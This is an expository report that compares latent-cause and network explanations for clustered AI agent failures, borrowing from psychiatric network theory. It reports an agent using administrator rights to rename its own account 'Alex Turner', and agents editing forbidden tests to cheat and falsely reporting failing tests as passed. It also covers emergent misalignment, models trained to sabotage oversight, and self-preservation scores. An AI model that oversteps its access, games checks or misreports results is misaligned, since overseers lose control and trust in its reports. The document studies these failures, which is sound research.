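# Causal networks and latent causes as explanations of AI agent failures

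## How long-running agents fail, and two explanations of why failures cluster

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and seeing the results. An agent that fails a long task has usually made several errors, and two competing explanations address why these errors occur together. One, the latent-cause view, is that the errors are signs of a single hidden property of the model or of its current state, much as a cough and a fever can be signs of one infection. The other, the network view, is that the errors cause one another. Researchers in psychiatry have had the same argument about the symptoms of mental disorders for almost two decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

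### What happens inside a run

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, software that assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and schedules checks. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop for a harness called OpenHands. At each step, the model receives the history and the newest observation, such as the output of a command or a text version of the open web page, and writes the next action. The harness executes the action and adds the result to the input for the next step.

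A model's context is the text it receives as input when it produces its next step. The context includes the model's own earlier output, so a false statement at step 10 is part of the input at step 11 unless something removes it.

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations on one task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, and so on up to x_T, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is what the agent observes afterwards. They define a task by the required final outcome, the conditions that must hold along the way, the actions the agent may take, and a budget.

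An error is a wrong step or a wrong state within a run. An agent that makes an error may still complete the task, for example by noticing that it sent a malformed tool call and sending a correct one. In Wang and colleagues' terms, an agent that discloses something it had no right to disclose has failed, even if its final answer is perfect.

In an example task from Xu and colleagues, an agent had to tidy up a project's list of open issues, notify the people responsible, run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, write a report on the result, and revise the report after feedback. It handled the issues, sent the messages, and downloaded the code, but it failed to run the script and earned no points for the report or the revision. It received 4 out of 8 points, but its final score was 25% because the benchmark reserves half the score for complete success. The failure to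 run the script may explain the other two failures, since the report depended on the script's output.

Suppose a task needs N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of an error-free run is then p^N, which falls below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a baseline, because agents can recover and errors may depend on one another. Failures cluster when a run that contains one error is more likely than average to contain others. The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated had an average of 2.9 failure labels each, which is consistent with several things going wrong in the same run but doesn't explain why they do.

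### The "Alex Turner" run

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, imitates a small software firm. It has 175 tasks, working copies of the kinds of websites such a firm uses (a code repository, a file store, a project tracker and a chat service), and simulated colleagues, each played by a language model with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. Xu and colleagues released the logs, and Wang and colleagues closely examined one, from a run by Amazon's Nova Pro. That 2024 model is far behind current ones, so the run is useful as an example but doesn't measure what agents can do now.

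The agent's task was to message a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat to ask where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The chat session had administrator rights. The agent opened the page for managing user accounts with its second browser action. Seven actions later, it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the staff directory now listed two people with that name.

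It then guessed addresses for the repository and the company wiki, but neither worked. Two web searches didn't help either. Next it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". After that, it replied 81 times to the harness's prompts to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server, and the account still under the wrong name.

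Xu and colleagues mention this pattern under the heading "Deceiving oneself", as a fake shortcut around the hard part of a task. They describe the agent as renaming another user, but in the log, it renamed itself. The correction matters a little because the agent renamed one account and sent the misdirected message to another, rather than disguising a colleague as Alex and then writing to that colleague. The connection between the rename and the message is less obvious than their summary suggests.

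### One weakness or a chain

On the latent-cause view, the errors in this run come from the same weakness, perhaps that Nova Pro seldom checks its assumptions against what is on the screen. It guessed two addresses. It called Mike Chen "Alex" although the message header showed the recipient's name, and it never went back to check. The rename fits less clearly, but there too the agent changed the directory when it could have searched it. If this explanation is right, the weakness was present before the first step, and the agent would probably have gone wrong in some other way if the rename had been blocked.

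Another run on the same benchmark fits this reading. An agent asked Alex whom it should introduce itself to next, and Alex named Chen Xinyi. The agent then declared the task finished without contacting her. A general failure to follow up would explain both cases. But Xu and colleagues do not name the model in that anecdote, and two stories picked for being striking are poor evidence of a common cause.

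The hidden property can also be temporary. An agent might lose track of its task halfway through a run, and that lapse might then cause several different errors. This is still a latent-cause explanation, but the cause is in the state of the run rather than in the trained model.

The network explanation starts with what each error left behind. The rename left a false entry in the directory. The message to Mike Chen left a record in the context that the agent had asked Alex Turner for the address. Given that record, waiting was hardly a mistake, since a person who really had written to Alex would also wait for a while. The agent's replies about waiting then accumulated in the context, and after a few dozen turns they made up most of the recent text. Because the model was built to continue text, this probably made another such reply more likely than a new action. The harness kept the loop going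 by prompting the agent to continue and never intervening.

Wang and colleagues lean towards this reading. They note that no single step is a familiar model error and write, "The damage comes from how the steps connect." The message almost certainly led to the waiting, because the agent kept naming Alex Turner as the person whose reply it expected. The link from the rename to the message is closer to a guess, because the log gives only the order of events and the agent might have picked Mike Chen anyway. Testing this link would require restarting the agent many times from just before the rename, with the rename blocked in some runs and allowed in others. Wang and colleagues worked from finished logs and did not re-run any agents.

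### The same dispute in psychiatry

A lung tumour can make a patient cough up blood, have chest pain and become short of breath. If chemotherapy destroys the tumour, the symptoms fade. In *A network theory of mental disorders*, Borsboom (2017) points out that for nearly all mental disorders, nobody has found a common cause like the tumour. He proposes that this is because no such cause exists, and that the symptoms cause each other.

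*Perceived Causal Networks*, a study of how useful therapists and patients find such symptom maps, describes depression in both ways. In the conventional version, depression is a disease that causes poor sleep, loss of pleasure and feelings of worthlessness. In the network version, poor sleep reduces a person's pleasure in things, the loss of pleasure leads to feelings of worthlessness, and those feelings disturb the person's sleep. This loop would explain why a depression can outlast the event that set it off. In the network version, the word "depression" refers only to the symptoms and the way they sustain one another, not to a separate disease.

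*Mental disorders as networks of problems* (Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2017) dates the idea to 2008 and the first empirical work to 2010. The debate between the network and latent-cause theories is still open. In the survey *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, clinicians largely agreed that symptoms form networks and that treatment changes how symptoms interact. Their answers were very mixed on where disorders come from and what a therapist should treat, which are the two points on which the theories disagree.

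### Two causal diagrams

Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) draw the two positions side by side in *A network theory of mental disorders*, a commentary with the same main title as Borsboom's paper. Applied to agents, the latent-cause drawing has a single circle at the top for an unobserved cause, such as a poor habit of checking. Arrows run from it to every failure type (altering shared records, guessing addresses, writing to the wrong person and waiting without end), but no arrows connect the failures to each other. The network drawing has no circle at the top, and its arrows run between the failures themselves, for instance from the misdirected message to the waiting. Some of these arrows may form loops. In this literature, the failure types are nodes and the links between them are edges.

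An arrow here stands for causation in the sense Borsboom takes from interventionist theories, where one symptom causes another if changing the first from outside would change the probability of the second. The two drawings therefore imply different results when somebody corrects one error during a run and leaves the model alone. If the latent-cause drawing is right, the other failures stay exactly as likely as before, but if the network drawing is right, the failures downstream of the correction become rarer.

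Without such an experiment, the drawings are much harder to tell apart, since both imply that failures occur together. But only the latent-cause drawing assumes that the failures are independent of each other once the hidden cause is held fixed. This assumption is called local independence, and the formal one-factor model expresses it as an equation. Blanchard and Heeren, in *Ongoing and future challenges of the network approach to psychopathology*, consider it unrealistic for mental disorders, because insomnia can cause fatigue, and fatigue can make it hard to concentrate.

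Real cases may mix the two. Borsboom's theory includes an "external field" of conditions outside the network that switch symptoms on, sometimes several at once. Examples are the death of a partner and inflammation in the patient's own body. For an agent, the counterpart might be a badly worded task or a confusing chat page. If mixtures are allowed, the disagreement is about which arrows account for most of the clustering.

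### What turns on the choice

Which explanation is right affects where to intervene. If one hidden weakness produces all the errors, the fix is to change the model, or its current state if the weakness lies there. Correcting errors one by one would leave the weakness in place.

If the errors feed one another, there are more places to intervene, which Borsboom sorts into three groups for psychiatry. A therapist can treat a symptom directly, remove an outside trigger, or weaken the connection between two symptoms. These groups apply fairly well to the "Alex Turner" run. Somebody could have corrected an error directly by re-sending the message to the right person. Taking away the agent's administrator rights would have removed an outside condition that made the rename possible. A rule that hands the run to a human after a few identical waiting turns would have broken the loop at the end. Wang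 and colleagues recommend this rule, a check that a message's recipient is the person it addresses, and a ban on changing the directory during a task that only requires reading it. They add that rolling the agent back to an earlier saved state would have left the account renamed.

A team that patches links when the weakness is general will see the failures return in other forms, while retraining a model because of a cascade that a recipient check would have stopped wastes money. A better model helps under either explanation, though, because an agent that makes fewer first errors also starts fewer cascades. The lower failure rate of newer models therefore does not favour one explanation over the other.

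### How much of the comparison is borrowed

Few researchers have debated agent failures in these terms. Wang and colleagues take their concepts from fault-tolerant computing, not from psychiatry, so the comparison between their chain of errors and a chain of symptoms is this report's inference.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which Borsboom co-authored, provides the closest direct link. The researchers searched twelve language models for internal features that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt or grandiosity. They then had each model answer the same 30 questions over 50 steps. For each question, the model could see only its previous answers to the other 29. During the first 25 steps, the researchers artificially raised one feature. Others rose with it, mostly within the same diagnosis,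 and many stayed up after the intervention ended. This is the self-sustaining pattern that the network theory describes, and it passed through text the model had written itself. But the questions asked about the symptoms directly, and the models weren't trying to complete a task, so the study doesn't show that task failures, such as the wrong recipient that led to 81 turns of waiting, spread in the same way.

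Some of the psychiatric arguments are also weaker when applied to agents. Blanchard and Heeren object to the disease model on the grounds that a tumour can exist without symptoms, whereas the idea of a mental disorder without symptoms makes no sense. This objection fails for agents, because a model that is bad at checking its assumptions may complete a hundred easy tasks without a visible error and still have that weakness. Agents are also much easier to experiment on than patients. An experimenter can copy a run at any step, delete one error from the context of one copy, and let the same model continue from both versions, which a clinician cannot do with a patient's insomnia.

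## The case for a latent cause

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on the others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, called g, contributed to all the scores. The latent-cause view of agent failures is that a single hidden quantity likewise contributes to all the types of failure, so the same equation describes both.

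### The one-factor model

x_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

The letter i stands for the thing being measured, such as a model or a run, and j stands for a failure type, such as a skipped check. The score x_ij is how badly i does on failure type j. Each i has a single value of the latent cause, θ_i (theta). The loading λ_j (lambda) is how strongly failure type j depends on the latent cause. ε_ij (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a weakness specific to that failure type. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that θ and all the scores have mean 0 and variance 1.

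In this equation, local independence means that the ε terms are unrelated to θ and to one another. Take two failure types, j and k, and multiply their equations together. Three of the four resulting products average out to zero, because each contains an ε that is unrelated to whatever it multiplies. The remaining product gives

corr(x_j, x_k) = λ_j λ_k

If skipped checks have a loading of 0.8 on θ and guessed addresses have a loading of 0.7, the two correlate at 0.56, although neither appears in the other's equation. Among runs with the same θ, they don't correlate.

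The same thing happens with errors that either occur or don't. Suppose half of an agent's runs start in a careless state. In a careless run, the agent has a 60% chance of skipping a check and, independently, a 60% chance of guessing an address. In the other runs, both chances are 10%. A guessed address will then appear in 53% of the runs with a skipped check and 25% of the runs without one. This difference comes entirely from the starting state, though someone reading the logs could mistake it for an effect of skipping the check. Whether or not the agent skips the check, the chance of a guess is 60% in careless runs and 10% in the rest.

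If all the loadings are positive, every pair of failure types must correlate positively. The model also restricts the sizes of the correlations. With four failure types, r₁₂ × r₃₄ has to equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, since both are the product of the same four loadings.

A good fit doesn't prove that θ is real. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two claims that share the name g. The statistical claim is that a single number summarises many test scores well, and the causal claim is that some real capacity produces those scores. Several theories of human intelligence accept the statistical claim but reject the causal one, including the theory that abilities strengthen one another as they develop.

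### What the letter i stands for

Researchers can fit the equation to compare different models, variants of one model (such as copies with different extra training), or moments within one run. The results mean different things in each case. In the last case, θ is a passing state of the agent.

A correlation across models need not hold across runs of a single model. If twenty models each have a fixed degree of carelessness θ, the careless ones make more errors of every kind, so failure types correlate across models. But θ never changes within any one of those models, so a skipped check in one run doesn't help predict whether the model will also guess an address in that run. A correlation can even have opposite signs at the two levels. For example, better models might write longer plans and make fewer errors, while each model writes its longest plans on the hard tasks where it makes the most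 errors.

Why those particular errors occurred together in the "Alex Turner" run is a question at the level of moments, but most of the evidence for latent causes is at the other two levels.

### Differences between models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, privacy protection, strategic deception and long-horizon sabotage. The scenarios simulate pressure, such as a user claiming expertise to make the model drop a correct criticism, or conflicting instructions given to a model with simulated tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the exact failure the scenario tests for) to 5 (exemplary).

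Models that did well on one behaviour mostly did well on the rest. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, with an average of 0.54. Petrova and Burden ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured 60.2% of the variation, and the next captured only 7.8%. They call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with g.

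With so few models, some large component will appear by chance, so the study compared its components with those from random data. The first component carried as much variance as 22.3 of the 37 behaviours, whereas the 95th percentile for random data was 5.3. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the pattern. No later component passed the test.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden infer that models with good general alignment show less self-preserving behaviour. This is difficult to reconcile with their scale, where 5 is exemplary and a negative loading therefore means that generally better models did slightly worse on the self-preservation scenarios. Either reading may overstate the relationship, because a loading this small means the general factor accounts for about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores. The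 safer conclusion is that the two are nearly unrelated.

The general factor may just be capability. For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the general factor correlated with capability at 0.72, so the two share about 52% of their variance. Petrova and Burden stress the remaining variance, though some of it must be measurement noise. The overlap matters less for the dispute about agents than it does for them, since a general lack of capability would also be a latent cause, and a rather plausible one.

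A better reason for caution is that the study has 24 models and 37 behaviours, which is too few models for the standard checks on whether data suit a factor analysis, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. They answer that several indicators agree, including Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, which was 0.978. But 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.54 produce that alpha by arithmetic, so it adds nothing to the average correlation.

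The 24 models are also not independent. Four come from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from Mistral, and the oldest are more than a year older than the newest. Krakauer raises this problem for capability benchmarks. Later models do better than early ones on everything, and developers train on overlapping collections of web text, both of which push all the correlations up. He also found signs that a general factor can weaken. On four capability benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, when some developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group had only four models, so the drop is weak evidence at best.

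Human raters scored 50 of the conversations, and their average scores correlated well with those of the judge, Claude, at 0.84. Claude and the human majority agreed much less on which listed faults a conversation contained, reaching 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that reacts to the general tone of an answer could get the overall scores about right and still make the 37 behaviours look more alike than they are.

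The scenarios add a further complication because many include a follow-up turn that runs only if the model has already shown some weakness. A model that slips early therefore faces more pressure than one that doesn't, and part of its low score may come from a small cascade of failures within the conversation.

Running each scenario as a separate conversation favours a shared cause, because a lie in one can't lead to a privacy breach in another through the context. The link between the two scores must come from the model or from how its developer trained it. Petrova and Burden note that developers may simply apply similar training to many behaviours at once. But because the scenarios are separate, the 95.3% figure is not evidence about what links two errors in a single run.

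### Differences between variants of one model

One way to avoid the differences between developers is to start from a single model and change it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, including power-seeking, agreeableness and risk affinity. They increased one propensity at a time and measured the effect on the others. They used four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, further training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. Only the last two change the model's weights.

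The other propensities moved too, typically by about a quarter as much as the target. To see whether they moved in groups, Hunter and colleagues took 19 of the propensities and treated the altered versions of each base model, between 73 and 89 of them, as a population of test-takers. Three factors came out:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking and sycophancy;
- agreeableness and care for the user, against punitiveness and spite;
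- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

Together they account for about half of the variance. All three recurred in each of the three base models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical loadings and shuffled data rarely exceed 0.58. However, two of these models, Qwen3.5-9B and its version from before instruction training, are closely related. The third is Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

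The three factors here are compatible with the single factor in Petrova and Burden's data, because overall quality of training differs much more between a Mistral model and a Claude model than between two copies of Qwen. Curiously, self-preservation is again the exception, with a near-zero loading (−0.07) on its nearest factor in Hunter and colleagues' analysis.

One-way effects are a problem for the causal reading of these factors. If training a model to be humble lowers narcissism by shifting a latent cause, then training for narcissism should lower humility. But humility training lowered narcissism by 0.59 on the study's standardised scale, while narcissism training barely changed humility (−0.08). More generally, when the team trained on example answers, the effect of one propensity on another correlated only weakly with the reverse effect (0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning).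 One-way effects fit direct causal links between traits better than a shared cause, although Hunter and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that example answers written to show one trait may always carry hints of others.

The number of factors is also somewhat uncertain. When the analysis includes only the versions trained on example answers, 14 to 18 per base model, the data support one or two factors. Answers were at most 512 tokens long, or a few paragraphs, and a single judge model scored them all. In an earlier version of the study, with a smaller Qwen model and six behavioural factors, the team searched for the factors in the model's internal activity and detected only one, empathy, more clearly than expected by chance. A set of behaviours can vary together even if no single internal quantity causes them to.

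### Features that researchers can change

The best evidence for a latent cause would be to find a candidate for θ inside a model, change it, and see several kinds of misbehaviour change with it. Work on emergent misalignment comes close. The term refers to a surprising result from 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

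In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Bad car advice and a suggestion to rob a bank seem to have little in common, so the team looked for something inside the model that could produce both.

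Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on a language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads and writes, and many concepts overlap in them. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model by adding some multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.

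The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The team compared their activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They steered with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get a chatbot to play a villain. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

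Steering sets θ in the equation from outside, which would be impossible if θ were only a summary of the scores. Each prompt starts a fresh conversation, so an earlier bad answer about cars can't have caused the bad answer about money.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four smaller open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They picked 25 to 39 candidate features per model, and about a fifth of these produced misalignment when the team steered with them. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Turning this feature up produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning of the same model. The best features in the other three models reached only 35%, 25% and 16%.

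The misalignment seems to depend on which features are steered, not only on how strongly. Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, and got almost no coherent misalignment. The random features' highest rates averaged 0.2% or lower, against 2% to 5% for the features chosen by meaning.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. Turning down one feature cut the misalignment rate of the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B to around 1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning up a feature tied to the assistant's normal role cut the rate after training on bad medical data from 23% to under 2%. Models trained on subtly harmful answers about security were harder to correct.

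Single internal features can cause broad misbehaviour, which is hard to explain without latent causes. But the data look more like the result of a few latent causes, each with its own symptoms, than of one cause for everything. In Wang and colleagues' work at OpenAI, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Different training sets also left different mixtures of features active. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across the different kinds of harmful training. If one cause were behind all the misalignment, suppressing the features that produce it should also remove it.

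Turning a feature far up shows that it can produce misbehaviour, but not that it usually does. Neither team tested whether the same feature explains why an ordinary model, without harmful fine-tuning, makes two errors in one afternoon.

### A darker character or a broken one

The persona account assumes that the misaligned model is playing a character reasonably well. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters.

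Models answered a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, with every question repeated ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two endpoints of the scale in 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and in 73% after it. Training on secure code, the harmless control, gave 48%. Across four model families, a measure of how stable the same character's answers were also fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. It fell by 60% in the harmless control, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any sort.

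The models hadn't become worse at everything. None of the four showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed a neutral instruction in the same format all 300 times. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 different characters spread over fewer dimensions than before, as we would expect if the model distinguished less between characters. The effect was concentrated in the last layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was about half a percentage point.

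Costa and Vicente say that collapse can occur together with a shift towards a darker character, so their account is only partly a rival. Both accounts are latent-cause explanations because they place the cause inside the model and before the first error. The two causes should produce different patterns in an agent's records, although this is an inference that none of these studies checked. An agent with a bad but stable character should fail in much the same way each time it repeats a task, while one with damaged character representations should fail differently each time.

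### States that change during a run

Everything above concerns properties that a model has before a task begins. One study, *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), measured a temporary state while agents worked. It looked for an internal sign that a task is going badly and examined whether it leads agents to cheat.

The team had three open models write 1,774 short stories about everyday jobs, from tuning a piano to recovering lost data. The job went well in some stories and badly in others, but the team told the models not to name feelings or state outright how the job was going. No story involved cheating. The team took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story and called this direction "task badness". To test it, they showed the models messages in which a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time and the tests had taken M seconds. Task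 badness rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, and barely changed with M.

The main experiment used coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. The instructions forbade changing the tests, so editing them was cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before a cheat. It barely changed in runs without cheating. After the agent edited the tests, task badness fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks.

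Steering suggests that the state helps cause the cheating. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate dose of task badness reduced cheating to 39%. Subtracting a direction for desperation reduced it only to 64%, and subtracting a random direction made no difference. On another task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, adding the same dose of task badness raised cheating to 87%. With moderate doses, the agent still recognised that the tests were impossible, but the steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes.

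A larger dose reduced cheating to zero, but only because the agent misjudged its results. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. If task badness were a general cause of errors with positive loadings on all of them, false beliefs about results should have decreased along with cheating, but they increased.

The results for the other two models are weaker. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating in both, and adding it raised cheating in Gemma-4-31B from 42% to 56%. Adding it did not raise cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, where task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating. Steering Gemma had no effect on a second task, where the rules left it unclear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

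The doses were also unnaturally large, with the moderate one about ten times the size of the rise that occurs before a cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think natural changes in the state account for only part of natural cheating, but add that steering at a single layer probably understates the state's role.

Even at face value, the experiment supports the latent-cause view less than it first seems to. In the one-factor model, θ influences errors and errors never influence θ. Here they do, since each failed test pushes task badness up. To describe this, the equation needs a time index t in place of i, and a companion:

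x_tj = λ_j θ_t + ε_tj

θ_(t+1) = φ θ_t + Σ_j β_j x_tj + noise

φ (phi) is how much of the state carries over to the next step, and β_j (beta) is how much an error of type j adds to it. If every β is zero, this is a pure latent cause that drifts by itself. If some β is positive, one error makes the next more likely by way of the internal state, and that is a cascade. Somebody who fixed the early failures would then prevent some of the later cheating, as the network view predicts. The description of the state as a cause and the description of the errors as a chain would both be true of the same run. (The equations are an extension for this comparison. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues do not fit a model of this kind.)

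### From short answers to long runs

Apart from the cheating experiment, the evidence comes from short exchanges. Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment using 30 answers to each of eight questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 prompts for their main score. Neither team tracked a persona feature through a long task with tools.

Latent differences should arguably matter more in long tasks. If one model makes an error on 1% of steps and another on 2%, a short test will hardly distinguish them. Over 69 steps with independent errors, the first finishes without an error half the time and the second only a quarter of the time. A small, stable weakness can therefore produce a large difference in results even if no error causes another.

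Short tests can also miss a tendency that appears in agent work. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature had become more active.

The argument for applying the persona studies' results to agent failures is weakest for ordinary errors, because those studies measured malicious or harmful answers. An agent that writes to Mike Chen and calls him Alex isn't being malicious, and a toxic persona would not explain why it then waited for 81 turns. A feature for carelessness might, but these studies didn't look for one. Capability, which overlaps with the general alignment factor by about half, is a more likely common cause of such errors than character.

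A long run also changes what the model reads. In an eight-question test, the context is one question, but by turn 80 of a long task it is mostly the agent's own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. These can change the model's state in ways that its fixed character doesn't determine. The cheating experiment provides some evidence on this, because the rise in task badness within a run predicted cheating better than its level did. If a property that the agent brought to the task decided the outcome, a high level should have distinguished the runs with cheating, but 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which cheating began in other runs. When a run with cheating was compared with one without, the run with cheating had the larger rise 77% of the time.

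## The case for a network of failures

The network theory of mental disorders rests on links like the one from failed tests to later cheating.

### Symptoms as parts of a disorder

Latent-cause models treat the symptoms of depression as measurements of something else, much as a thermometer reading measures a fever but isn't part of it. Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues argue in *Comorbidity* (2010) that the symptoms are parts of the depression. *A Network Perspective on the Comorbidity of Personality Disorders and Mental Disorders*, which follows Borsboom and Cramer (2013) on this point, offers the analogy that the canine family consists of dogs, wolves and jackals but does not cause them.

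The theory requires the links between symptoms to be real, but they can have steps in between. Poor sleep causes fatigue through processes in the body, and Cramer and colleagues still call this link direct because it isn't a by-product of a shared cause. Links can also form loops, as when poor sleep leads to feelings of worthlessness that disturb sleep further. The one-factor model doesn't allow such loops.

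Borsboom later condensed the theory into five principles. A disorder consists of interacting components, the components are the symptoms in the diagnostic manuals, and direct causal links connect them. Some groups of symptoms are more tightly linked than others, and these groups are the disorders named in the manuals. The fifth principle is hysteresis, which means that symptoms in a strongly connected network keep each other going after their original trigger has disappeared.

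A link between symptoms can also run through society. Borsboom's example is heroin dependence, which brings people into contact with the police in countries that ban heroin. An agent's failures could similarly be linked through its harness. In the "Alex Turner" run, one waiting reply led to the next partly because the harness kept prompting the agent to continue. If links can run through the harness, a failure network belongs to the model and its harness together, and the same model could have a different network in a different harness.

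The theory also explains comorbidity, the presence of two or more disorders in one person. Roughly 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder receive a further diagnosis. On the latent-cause view, the two underlying disorders must be correlated, whereas on the network view, the disorders share symptoms or have symptoms that affect each other, so symptoms of one disorder can set off symptoms of the other. Somebody with post-traumatic stress disorder may sleep badly, and the resulting fatigue and poor concentration are also symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety. These shared symptoms are called bridge symptoms.

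*The Small World of Psychopathology* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2011) drew a network from the overlap of symptoms in the American diagnostic manual. Half of the symptoms were connected, and the distance between two disorders in the network predicted how often people had both. The 2010 paper had tested the idea on survey data about depression and anxiety. A model in which the two disorders were connected only through bridge symptoms fitted better than one in which all the symptoms were unrelated. But nobody believes the symptoms are all unrelated, and the paper warns against concluding much from one fit.

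A false belief could plausibly link different kinds of agent failure. An agent that wrongly believes it has saved a file may run broken code and send a colleague an untrue report. These look like failures of two different skills, even though the same belief led to both.

### Three failure types that trigger each other

A small model shows how much clustering links can produce without any latent cause. Take three failure types: a false belief, a repeated invalid action and a skipped check. At any moment, each is either active or not, with

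P(active) = σ(τ + w × number of others active)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The threshold τ (tau) sets the probability of a failure when the other two are absent, and w is the strength of the links.

With τ = −3, a failure type has a probability of 1 / (1 + e³) = 4.7% when the other two are absent. With w = 2, the probability rises to σ(−1) = 26.9% when one other failure is active and to σ(1) = 73.1% when both are.

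How often do all three occur together? The Ising model, which comes from physics, gives each combination of active and inactive failures a weight:

weight = e^(τ × number active + w × number of active pairs)

The probability of a combination is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. This agrees with the first formula, because activating one more failure multiplies the weight by e^(τ + w × number of others active), which is exactly the odds that the first formula gives. For w = 2, the weights are:

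- none active: e⁰ = 1
- one active, in three possible ways: 3 × e^(−3) = 0.149
- two active, in three possible ways: 3 × e^(−6 + 2) = 0.055
- all three active, which makes three pairs: e^(−9 + 6) = 0.050

The four weights add up to 1.254. All three failures are inactive 1 / 1.254 = 79.7% of the time and all three are active 0.050 / 1.254 = 4.0% of the time. With w = 3, the weights become 1, 0.149, 0.149 and e^(−9 + 9) = 1, which add up to 2.299. The all-inactive and all-active states are now equally likely, at 1 / 2.299 = 43.5% each.

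| Link strength w | None active | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 12.9% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 85.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 43.5% |

Raising w from 0 to 1 makes hardly any visible difference, while raising it from 2 to 3 makes all three failures occur together eleven times as often. At w = 3 the intermediate states are rare, so an agent would tend to have either none of the failures or all three. Someone reading its logs could easily conclude that it alternates between good and bad periods, and look for a hidden cause of the bad ones.

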